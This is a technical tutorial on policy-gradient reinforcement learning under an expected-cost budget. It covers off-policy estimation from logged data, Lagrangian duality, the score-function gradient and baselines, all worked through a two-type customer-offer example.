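# Policy-gradient learning under a cost budget: the Lagrangian penalty and unbiased gradients from logged data

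## Logged decisions, rewards, costs and what an unbiased estimate is

Policy-gradient learning under a cost budget trains a decision rule, or policy, to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within a fixed limit. The policy has adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the objective fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. The usual way to include the budget is to multiply the cost by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward. The resulting objective is called the Lagrangian.

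The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. Usually the learner runs its current policy, observes the results and adjusts the policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that live trials can be expensive, as in robotics, or dangerous, as in driving and health care. An organisation that has made the same kind of decision for years can usually train on its records instead. But those decisions were made by a different policy from the one being trained. Whether a gradient computed from the records is right on average depends on how the records were generated and on the formula applied to them.

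### One decision at a time

In the simplest version of the problem, a context x arrives, which is whatever the decision-maker knows about the case. The policy picks one action a, and a reward r and a cost c follow. The action does not affect later contexts. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. A policy π is a table of probabilities, or a function that produces them, where π(a | x) is the chance of picking action a in context x. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies this notation to recommender systems, where x is a user profile and a is an item, and to language models, where x is a prompt and a is a token.

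Budgets of this kind arise in marketing, medicine and computing. Lin, Yang and Mo (2026), in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, choose which users of a web platform should get a costly promotion. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) allocates hepatitis C treatment to patients who also have HIV. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, decide which language model to call for each task while staying within a budget.

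Learning from such decisions is hard because nobody sees the outcome of an action the policy did not take. In ordinary supervised learning, a photograph labelled "dog" lets a programmer score every guess a classifier might have made. A click on a sports headline, by contrast, gives no information about the politics headline that the site could have shown instead. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) calls the first situation full feedback and the second partial feedback. In causal inference, each customer has two potential outcomes, one with an advertisement and one without, and the advertiser observes only the one that matches the action taken (Pillai, 2026, *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits*).

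If a site has only ever shown sports headlines to some group of readers, a million more records of sports headlines will not help estimate how those readers would respond to a politics headline. The old policy must sometimes have tried the alternative, which in practice means that it chose partly at random.

### What a log must contain

A usable log has one row per decision, and each row records the context, the action, the propensity, the reward and the cost. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy, written π0, chose that action in that context. Importance weights are a standard correction for the logging policy choosing some actions more often than others. They divide by the propensity, so an error in the propensity causes an error in the estimate.

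The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists common errors of this kind. Some systems store the context as a reference to a database that later changes, so the row points to facts the policy never had. Others lose rewards, or attach them to the wrong decision, because a click may arrive long after the choice and through a different channel. Agarwal and colleagues encountered another failure at the news site MSN. Editors there sometimes lock a story in place, which can override the learning system's choice. Typical systems record only the editor's story, so the row pairs that story with the probability of the one the learning system chose.

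Sometimes the action itself is missing from the log. In *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing*, Sundberg, Ghani and colleagues (2026) show that when some patients' treatments are not recorded, the value of a treatment policy cannot be recovered without a further assumption about why they are missing. One such assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics and outcome, whether the treatment was recorded does not depend on which treatment the patient received.

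Reward and cost should be logged in separate columns. The textbook generally advises logging the whole observable outcome, since the definition of reward may change later. With a budget, the Lagrangian weight on cost also changes during training, so a log that holds only reward minus weighted cost, computed with an old weight, is of little use. In some applications the cost column is redundant because the cost of each action is known in advance. Lin and colleagues assume this, with a cost of zero for sending no promotion. In the language-model case, the cost depends on the length of the response, so Qin and colleagues treat it as known only after the call.

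Two assumptions about how the log was produced do not appear in any of its columns. The first is that nothing outside the recorded context influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This fails if, for example, a salesperson gives discounts to customers who look keen but doesn't record the keenness. The assumption holds by construction when a program randomises with probabilities that depend only on recorded facts. For historical data, Lin and colleagues assume that it holds. The second is that one person's outcome does not depend on what others received. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, find this reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot and doubtful for social platforms.

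### Expected reward and expected cost

Write p(x) for the frequency of context x, and r(x, a) and c(x, a) for the expected reward and expected cost of action a in that context. A policy's expected reward V and expected cost C are then

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a)

C(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) c(x, a)

The two formulas have the same form, so almost any method for estimating V also works for C. The task is to find the policy with the highest V among the feasible policies, which are those with C(π) ≤ B, where B is the budget per decision. Sundberg and colleagues use a special case in which every treatment counts as one unit and B is the largest share of the population that can be treated.

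All the calculations that follow use an example with two kinds of customer. The reward is 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of a purchase. Sending an offer costs 1, sending none costs 0, and the budget is 0.6 per customer.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward with the offer | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward without it | 0.2 | 0.3 |
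| Chance of an offer under the logging policy π0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of an offer under the target policy πθ, at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The target policy is the one in training. It has one parameter per type, a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of making the offer:

πθ(offer | type k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θₖ))

Both logits start at zero, which gives the probability of 0.5 in the table. Raising θ₁ makes offers to type 1 more likely and doesn't change the probability of offers to type 2.

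A type 1 customer who got the offer and bought appears in the log as (type 1, offer, 0.2, 1, 1). One who got no offer and did not buy appears as (type 1, no offer, 0.8, 0, 0). The propensity in the second row is 0.8 because it is the probability of the action taken, which was to send no offer.

On average, 1,000 logged customers include 500 of each type. Of the type 1 customers, 100 get the offer and 60 of them buy, while 400 get no offer and 80 of them buy. Of the type 2 customers, 250 get the offer and 125 of them buy, while 250 get no offer and 75 of them buy. This makes 340 purchases and 350 offers, so V(π0) = 0.34 and C(π0) = 0.35. The 400 type 1 customers without an offer would have made 240 purchases on average if they had received one, but that figure comes from the table above, not from the log.

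The formulas give V(πθ) = 0.40 and C(πθ) = 0.50 for the initial target policy, so it is feasible and slightly under budget. Making the offer to everyone would raise the expected reward to 0.55, but the expected cost would be 1, far over the limit.

The limit here applies to expected cost, so it is weaker than a cap on the money actually spent. A policy that makes the offer to every customer with probability 0.6 meets the budget exactly. Over 1,000 customers it spends 600 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, so it spends more than 600 in nearly half of such runs. A strict cap on total spending needs a separate mechanism to enforce it. Pillai derives a decision rule from the expected budget, then checks before each advertisement that the remaining money covers its cost.

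### Bias, variance and consistency

Cunningham (2026), in *Estimators and Their Properties*, distinguishes the estimand, the estimator and the estimate. The estimand is the fixed, unknown quantity of interest, for instance V(πθ). An estimator is a formula applied to data, and an estimate is the resulting number. Because the data are random, the estimator is random too, and another thousand customers would give a different estimate. The estimator's bias is its average over repeated samples minus the estimand, and it is unbiased if its bias is zero. Its variance measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Its mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

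The simplest way to estimate V(πθ) from the log is to average the reward column. Over repeated logs this estimate averages 0.34, but the true value is 0.40, so the bias is −0.06. Adding rows reduces the variance but not the bias. With 100 rows the variance is about 0.0022 and the squared bias is 0.0036. With 10,000 rows the variance is about 0.00002 and the squared bias is unchanged. Averaging the cost column does more harm because it gives 0.35 for every policy, so a policy that makes the offer to everyone would seem to fit comfortably within the budget.

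An estimator is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the estimand, with probability approaching one, as the data grow. The lazy average is a consistent estimator of V(π0) but not of V(πθ). Neither consistency nor unbiasedness implies the other. Cunningham's example of an unbiased but inconsistent estimator uses only the first observation. In the running example, the first customer's reward has a mean of 0.34, exactly V(π0), but its variance stays at 0.224 however long the log becomes. The sample variance formula that divides by n is biased but consistent. On average it gives (n − 1)/n times the true variance, a shortfall of 10 per cent with ten observations and 0.1 per cent with a thousand.

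Variance depends on which policy collected the data as well as on how much data there is. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 actions, with a target policy that spreads its probability evenly over the ten best. They compared a log from a policy that chose uniformly among all 10,000 with a log from one that chose among the ten actions that noisy estimates ranked highest. A thousand rows of the second log gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 rows of the first.

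Accepting a small bias can often reduce variance a lot. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) measures the effect of rescaling the weights on logged records so that they average one, which generally means the estimator is no longer exactly unbiased. In one difficult test condition, rescaling raised one estimator's squared bias from 0.25 to 1.02 but cut its variance from 128 to 5.6, so its mean squared error fell from 128 to 6.6. Low variance alone does not make an estimator accurate, however. Douglas and colleagues mention the extreme case of a log that contains only actions the target policy would never take, for which the standard weighted estimate is always zero and so has no variance.

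Cunningham ranks unbiasedness third, after consistency and low mean squared error. Lauritzen (2004), in *Properties of Estimators*, puts less weight on consistency, which may matter little at the sample size one actually has, and values unbiasedness for a reason that applies directly to gradients, namely that an average of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased. The gradient has one entry per parameter, two in the running example, and an estimate of it is unbiased if every entry is right on average. Training uses a great many such estimates, most of them from small and noisy batches. Independent errors in these estimates tend to cancel, but a bias that points the same way in every batch accumulates and steadily moves the parameters towards the wrong policy.

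The guarantee of unbiasedness applies only to parameters fixed before anyone looks at the data, and it concerns an average over fresh logs. A training run usually goes through a single log many times, so the same chance errors affect every pass. Lauritzen also notes that a function of an unbiased estimate is generally biased unless the function is linear, apart from an added constant. Suppose V is known to be 0.40 and an unbiased estimate of a true cost of 0.50 comes out as 0.40 or 0.60 with equal chance. The estimated reward per unit of cost is then 1.00 or 0.67, which averages 0.83, while the true ratio is 0.80. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost estimate from the reward introduces no such bias.

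## Writing the budget as a constraint and forming the Lagrangian

### What the budget limits

A budget can limit the average cost, as it has so far. It can also limit the probability of overspending, or the cost of every single decision. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, calls these expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints. With Z for the cost in question and δ for the tolerated probability of overspending, they are

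E[Z] ≤ B

P(Z > B) ≤ δ

P(Z ≤ B) = 1

Let Z be the cost of serving one customer in the running example, where an offer costs 1 and the budget is 0.6. The almost-sure version forbids every offer, so the expected reward is only the 0.25 purchases per customer that happen without one. The chance version with δ = 0.05 permits offers to 5 per cent of customers, which gives an expected reward of 0.27 if all of them are type 1. The average version permits offers to 60 per cent of customers.

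Limits on single decisions suit cases where one decision can do harm, such as choosing a drug dose. A marketing manager usually cares about total spending. In a campaign with 1,000 customers and money for 600 offers, a policy that decides on each customer independently and aims for 600 offers has a nearly even chance of overspending. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, it has to aim for about 574 offers, which loses about five purchases per campaign. A policy that counts its offers and stops after the 600th never overspends and loses only about two purchases.

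An average budget can be a reasonable starting point even for a strict cap. Lin and colleagues compare their algorithm, which enforces a strict cap, with the best policy under the average budget. Any policy that always stays within the cap also does so on average, so this benchmark is an upper bound on how well a strictly capped policy can perform.

A limit on average damage can permit very uneven results. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move right ends both. Under a strict limit of five units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under an average limit of five, the paper's solution goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn an average reward of five, but under the average limit, damage exceeds five in about a third of episodes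 and exceeds ten in about one in seven.

A chance constraint has a different weakness: it doesn't limit the size of an overspend, as Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. If 5 per cent of campaigns exceed the cap, it makes no difference whether they exceed it by one offer or by 300. They also study a limit on conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost in the worst cases. For the policy that averages 600 offers, the worst 5 per cent of campaigns use about 632 on average.

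*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expected-cost limit can imply a chance constraint if the cumulative cost is suitably chosen, although the two are not equivalent. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a forbidden area. If its expected total cost is at most 0.05, its probability of entering the area is also at most 0.05. But a robot that enters in 1 per cent of runs and stays for 100 steps each time has an expected total cost of 1, so it fails the cost limit even though it meets the probability limit.

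The average version is also easier to solve. As McMahan explains, linear programming finds the best randomised policy under expected-cost limits in polynomial time. With chance or almost-sure limits, the problem is NP-hard even for randomised policies, so no polynomial-time method solves it exactly unless P = NP. McMahan's own algorithm avoids this difficulty by allowing a small overshoot of the budget.

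### The Lagrangian and the dual function

With the budget on expected cost, the problem is to maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B. Write V* for the highest value that a feasible policy can reach. The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − B), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost above the budget and the bonus for each unit below it.

To see how this relates to the original problem, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy overspends, the opponent raises λ without limit and L falls to minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, λ = 0 is the best the opponent can do, and L equals V(π). The constrained problem is therefore the same as a max-min problem:

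V* = max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)]

The dual problem reverses the order, so that the price comes first and the policy responds:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of g(λ)

Here g is the dual function. It is easy to calculate when the expected rewards and costs are known, because the Lagrangian splits into one term per context:

L(π, λ) = λB + Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) [r(x, a) − λc(x, a)]

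For a given λ, the best policy takes the action with the highest penalised reward r − λc in each context. In the example, an offer raises the chance of a purchase by 0.4 for type 1 and by 0.2 for type 2. Offers to type 1 are therefore worthwhile when λ is below 0.4, and offers to type 2 when λ is below 0.2.

| λ | Policy that maximises L | Its expected cost | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offer to everyone | 1 | 0.55 |
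| 0.1 | Offer to everyone | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | Offer to all of type 1 and any share of type 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | Offer to type 1 only | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | Offer to any share of type 1 and none of type 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | No offers | 0 | 0.55 |

The dual function is never below V*. To prove this, take any feasible policy π and any λ ≥ 0. Since C(π) − B is zero or negative, subtracting λ times it cannot lower the value, so V(π) ≤ L(π, λ). And L(π, λ) ≤ g(λ), because g(λ) is the maximum over all policies. Together,

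V(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ g(λ)

This result is weak duality, and it holds for any class of policies. Each multiplier λ gives an upper bound on the value of every feasible policy. At λ = 0.3 the bound is 0.48, so a feasible policy worth 0.45 is at most 0.03 below the best. The lowest bound in the example is D* = 0.47, at λ = 0.2. The difference D* − V* is the duality gap.

### The best policy in the example

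Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of an offer to each type. Then

V = 0.25 + 0.2p₁ + 0.1p₂

C = 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂

Each unit of budget yields 0.4 extra purchases when spent on type 1 and 0.2 when spent on type 2. Offers therefore go to type 1 first, and covering all of type 1 uses 0.5 units. The remaining 0.1 covers offers to 20 per cent of type 2. The expected reward is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.47. This equals the lowest upper bound, so no feasible policy can do better and the duality gap is zero.

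*Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) proves that the same rule works in general for a choice between treating and not treating. The rule ranks people by expected benefit per unit of expected cost, treats from the top, and randomises among those exactly at the threshold. The policy spends exactly B unless the budget covers everyone who benefits. When there are several possible treatments per person, *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (2023) ranks upgrades instead of people. Suppose a double-size offer cost 2 and raised type 1's chance of buying by 0.5 instead of 0.4. The upgrade would add 0.1 expected purchases for one extra unit of cost, so it would rank below a first offer to type 2.

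Only one of the two types gets a random decision here, which fits a wider pattern. For long-run average rewards and costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that with K constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

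### Why randomised policies leave no gap

The gap in the example is zero because of a general property of randomised policies. If we use one policy with probability κ and another with probability 1 − κ, the mixture's expected reward is the average of their expected rewards with weights κ and 1 − κ, and its expected cost is the same weighted average of their expected costs. Let v(b) be the highest expected reward that any randomised policy can earn with expected cost at most b, so that v(B) = V*. Because we can mix policies, v is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph.

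A concave graph has a straight line that touches it at B and lies nowhere below it. Call the slope of that line λ*. It is zero or positive, since a larger budget never reduces the best reward. For every b,

v(b) ≤ V* + λ*(b − B)

Any policy π, feasible or not, satisfies V(π) ≤ v(C(π)). Setting b = C(π) and rearranging gives L(π, λ*) ≤ V*. This holds for every policy, so g(λ*) ≤ V*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so g(λ*) = V*, which is strong duality.

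The usual statement also requires Slater's condition, which here means that some policy has expected cost strictly below B. Without such a policy, B is the lowest attainable expected cost, and the touching line could be vertical, with no finite slope. In the example, a policy that never makes an offer meets the condition. If there are finitely many contexts and actions, the problem is a linear program, and it is enough for some policy to have expected cost at most B.

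Any strictly feasible policy also gives an upper bound on the multiplier. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that λ* is at most the gap between V* and the policy's reward, divided by the policy's unspent budget. The policy with no offers gives a bound of 0.22/0.6, or about 0.37. The policy that makes offers only to type 1 gives 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, which equals λ*.

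#### Decisions in sequence

When actions affect later states, expected reward is no longer linear in the action probabilities, because probabilities from successive steps multiply. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. Ding and colleagues cite the standard reference, Altman's 1999 book of that name, for strong duality. The proof replaces action probabilities with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps. Total reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, the set of achievable frequencies is convex, and a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce any of them. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this to reduce the finite case to linear-programming duality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning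 Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for continuous states and actions too, given bounded rewards and Slater's condition.

Mixing also works for some limits on probability, since a probability is the expected value of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses mixing to prove strong duality for a limit on the probability of ever violating a constraint. Strong duality fails in a case in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), where each policy is scored under the worst transition probabilities in some range. A policy that depends only on the current state may reproduce a mixture under one set of transition probabilities but not under another.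 The duality gap disappears if the range contains only one model.

### When the policy class is restricted

The proof fails if policies must be deterministic, because a mixture of two deterministic policies is not deterministic. In the example, the four deterministic policies earn 0.25 with no offers, 0.35 with offers to type 2 only, 0.45 with offers to type 1 only, and 0.55 with offers to everyone. The last has a cost of 1, which exceeds the budget, so the best feasible value is 0.45. The dual function stays the same because some deterministic policy maximises L at every value of the multiplier. D* is therefore still 0.47, and the duality gap is 0.02.

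This gap affects Pillai's decision rule, which treats a customer only if the benefit per unit of cost is strictly above λ, and sets λ to the lowest value that keeps expected spending within budget. In the example, the rule sets λ = 0.2 and makes offers only to type 1, for 0.45. Pillai states that the rule is optimal under an average budget, but this holds only if no sizeable group is exactly at the threshold. With many slightly different customers, such ties would be rare and the loss small.

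*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) mentions accountability and explainability as possible reasons to accept the loss from using a deterministic policy, since a firm may struggle to justify random decisions. The same post shows that in sequential problems, even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard.

A restricted class can also lose reward without any duality gap. A policy with a single logit for both types must make offers to both with the same probability. The best such probability is 0.6, which gives a reward of 0.43. The dual problem for this class also gives 0.43, at λ = 0.3, so a zero gap does not show whether the class contains a good policy. With one logit per type, the policy can get arbitrarily close to a reward of 0.47 but cannot reach it, because p₁ = 1 requires an infinite logit.

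Paternain and colleagues bound how far the dual value can fall below the unrestricted optimum when the policy is a neural network. The bound is proportional to the network class's largest error in approximating any policy. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal by a safe bridge instead of a shorter unsafe one. The gap grew when they made the policy treat larger blocks of neighbouring squares as one, and with very large blocks the agent failed to learn a successful route.

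### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Suppose someone knows that λ* = 0.2 and simply maximises L at that price. With p₁ = 1, the Lagrangian is

L = 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.1 + (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2)p₂ = 0.47

The term in p₂ vanishes because the expected gain from an offer to a type 2 customer equals its penalty. Every p₂ from 0 to 1 therefore maximises L, with expected costs from 0.5 to 1. At λ = 0.19 the only maximiser makes offers to everyone, and at λ = 0.21 the only maximiser makes offers just to type 1. No value of λ makes the policy that spends 0.6 the only maximiser.

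A policy that maximises L at λ* is optimal if it is also feasible and satisfies λ*(C − B) = 0, which means that C = B whenever λ* is positive. Such a policy has V = L = g(λ*), and no feasible policy can have a higher V. In the example, these conditions give C = 0.6 and hence p₂ = 0.2.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker case. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much as possible in a hallway between them. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or go back. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability is optimal and gives a third of the time in each place. But if either room has a higher reward than the hallway, the agent stays in the room with the highest reward. If the hallway has a higher reward than both rooms, the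 agent spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the rooms. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is equally good. Some of the same researchers had described the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent in their 2019 proof of a zero gap. The later example narrows that claim, since the two problems share an optimal value but not necessarily their optimal policies.

A gradient-based training run may therefore stop at any of the tied policies or keep moving among them as the multiplier changes.

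### The multiplier as a price

The slope of v at the budget is the reward gained per extra unit of budget. In the example,

v(b) = 0.25 + 0.4b for b up to 0.5

v(b) = 0.35 + 0.2b for b from 0.5 to 1

and v(b) stays at 0.55 after that. At a budget of 0.6 the slope is 0.2, which is λ*. Raising the budget to 0.61 pays for ten more offers per 1,000 customers, all of them to type 2, and brings two more purchases.

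Economists call the multiplier a shadow price, and it can help the firm judge whether its budget is sensible. If an offer costs £10 and a purchase brings in £40, the last offers bring in only £8 each, so the firm would do better to cut the budget to 0.5. The remaining offers bring in £16 each. The price applies only near the current budget. At exactly 0.5, an extra unit of budget adds 0.2 expected purchases and removing a unit loses 0.4, and any multiplier between those values solves the dual problem. Above a budget of 1, the multiplier is zero because nobody is left to treat.

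### A hand-set penalty or a stated budget

Many practitioners skip the budget and maximise V − λC with a fixed penalty λ. This objective differs from L only by the constant λB, so both have the same gradient. The budget affects training only if λ depends on it.

A fixed penalty therefore sets the exchange rate between reward and cost and lets spending vary. With λ = 0.3 in the example, the policy spends 0.5. If offers raised type 2 purchases by 0.35 instead of 0.2, the same penalty would double spending to 1. With a budget of 0.6, spending would stay within the budget and the penalty would rise instead.

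Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalties across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. When they adjusted the multiplier during training, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid hit the target. Accuracy was 84 per cent, against 74 per cent for the closest penalty. They accept that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, but it would have taken more training runs. In another of their examples, finding the right penalty took seven.

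They also object that a fixed penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. Lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, but raising a budget from 0.6 to 0.7 is a visible decision that somebody has to defend. However, Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences with no clear threshold. If the firm above has no fixed marketing budget and wants only profit, its penalty is £10 per offer divided by £40 per purchase, or 0.25, and a spending limit could only reduce its profit.

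## Deriving the policy gradient of the penalised objective

With λ fixed, training updates θ by gradient ascent on L. In the running example, the table of purchase rates is enough to calculate the gradient. A real firm does not know its purchase rates, so it needs to express the gradient as an average over decisions it can observe.

### The score-function identity

Start from the Lagrangian, with one term per context:

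L(πθ, λ) = λB + Σₓ p(x) Σₐ πθ(a | x) [r(x, a) − λc(x, a)]

The term λB is constant in θ and drops out. In the rest, θ affects only the action probabilities:

∇L = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ [r(x, a) − λc(x, a)] ∇πθ(a | x)

This is not yet an average, because the weights ∇πθ(a | x) are not probabilities. Some are negative, and over all the actions in a context they sum to zero. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, lets us replace ∇π with π ∇ log π:

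∇L = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ πθ(a | x) [r(x, a) − λc(x, a)] ∇ log πθ(a | x)

∇L = E[(r − λc) ∇ log πθ(a | x)]

The expectation is over the contexts that arrive and the actions the target policy picks. The score, ∇ log πθ(a | x), is a vector that points in the direction that makes action a more likely in context x. The gradient is the average of the penalised reward times the score. The reward and cost observed after one decision can replace r(x, a) and c(x, a), which are their averages given x and a.

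*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces this identity to several groups in the 1960s, one of which worked on nuclear reactor design. Ronald Williams brought it to reinforcement learning in 1992 as the REINFORCE algorithm. REINFORCE makes a decision with the current policy, multiplies the resulting reward by the score, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the product. A cost penalty changes only the number that multiplies the score. The identity also has a version for sequential decisions, with cumulative reward and cost in place of r and c. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the budget term drops out of this version too, because it is constant.

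### The gradient in the example

For a policy with one logit per type, the score for θ₁ is 1 − p₁ when a type 1 customer gets the offer and −p₁ when that customer does not. It is zero for type 2 customers, whose decisions do not depend on θ₁. With λ = 0.1 and both probabilities at 0.5, one decision can have these results:

| Customer and outcome | Probability | Penalised reward | Score for θ₁ | Product |
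|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, offer, buys | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Type 1, offer, does not buy | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Type 1, no offer, buys | 0.05 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Type 1, no offer, does not buy | 0.20 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Type 2, any outcome | 0.50 | varies | 0 | 0 |

The average product is 0.0675 − 0.005 − 0.025 = 0.0375, which is the gradient for the type 1 logit. The same calculation for type 2 gives 0.0125.

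Differentiating L directly confirms the first figure. In terms of the offer probabilities,

L = 0.25 + 0.2p₁ + 0.1p₂ − 0.1(0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂ − 0.6)

The slope in p₁ is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The probability p₁ changes with θ₁ at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) = 0.25, so the slope in θ₁ is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375.

Both entries are positive, so the first step raises both offer probabilities. The slopes of L in p₁ and p₂ stay positive throughout training, so the policy moves towards making offers to everyone, which maximises L at this multiplier but exceeds the budget. At λ = 0.3 and the same starting probabilities, the entries are 0.0125 and −0.0125, so the next step lowers the offer probability for type 2.

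### What the derivation needs

The policy must choose at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with θ. A deterministic rule has no usable score because its probabilities jump between 0 and 1. A firm that wants a deterministic policy can still train a random one and remove the randomness afterwards. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding noise to the actions or parameters of a deterministic policy during training.

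The derivation also moves the gradient inside the sums. This is always valid for finitely many contexts and actions, but it can fail with continuous actions, where the sum becomes an integral. Mohamed and colleagues give an example that amounts to a policy that picks a number uniformly between 0 and θ and earns that number as its reward. The expected reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2. The score is −1/θ for every possible action, so the identity gives −1/2, which has the wrong sign. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2020) derives the policy gradient by using the current policy's decisions to estimate the value of a slightly different policy, then letting the difference shrink to zero. This helps explain the failure, because a slightly larger θ permits actions that the current policy never takes, so its decisions contain no information about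 them.

The multiplier λ must stay fixed while the gradient is computed. If λ depended on θ, the gradient would include the extra term −(C − B)∇λ.

Finally, the reward and cost of a given action must not depend on θ. If they do, the product rule adds their own gradients to the average, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, prove in general form. When only the cost depends on θ, the result is

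∇L = E[(r − λc) ∇ log πθ(a | x)] − λE[∇c]

Suppose a supplier raises its price with volume, so that each offer to a type 1 customer costs 2p₁. At p₁ = 0.5 an offer still costs 1, and the first term is still 0.0375. But E[∇c] is now 0.125, because each extra offer raises the price of all the others. The true gradient is 0.0375 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.025, so a program that ignores the extra term overstates the gradient by 50%.

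The opposite mistake, keeping only the extra term, occurs in language-model training. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy πref, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one sampled action, the KL penalty is log πθ(a | x) − log πref(a | x). The gradient of this sampled penalty is the score, which averages to zero, so the true gradient comes entirely from the first term of the formula. Automatic differentiation of the sampled penalty computes only the second term. For a type 1 customer with an offer probability of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.2, the true gradient of the divergence is about 0.35, but the derivative of the sampled penalty averages to zero.

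Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, report that several open-source projects differentiate sampled estimates of the divergence in this way. When Tang and Munos trained a small policy with the derivative of the plain estimate, the divergence it was meant to reduce went up, probably because the updates were pure noise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) fixes this by subtracting the penalty from the reward, so that the score multiplies it like any other cost.

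### Noise and baselines

A gradient estimated from one decision is noisy. In the table above, the products range from −0.5 to 0.45 around a mean of 0.0375. Their variance is 0.0417, so the standard deviation is about 0.20, more than five times the gradient. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 3,000 customers, each served by the current policy.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x) from the penalised reward. The baseline may depend on the context but not on the action. For any one context, its contribution to the average is

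Σₐ πθ(a | x) b(x) ∇ log πθ(a | x) = b(x) ∇ Σₐ πθ(a | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The baseline leaves the mean unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one. Using type 1's average penalised reward, 0.35, as its baseline reduces the variance to 0.0264, so the same precision requires about 1,900 customers. A purchase without an offer now contributes −0.325 instead of −0.5, and a customer who neither gets an offer nor buys contributes 0.175 instead of 0.

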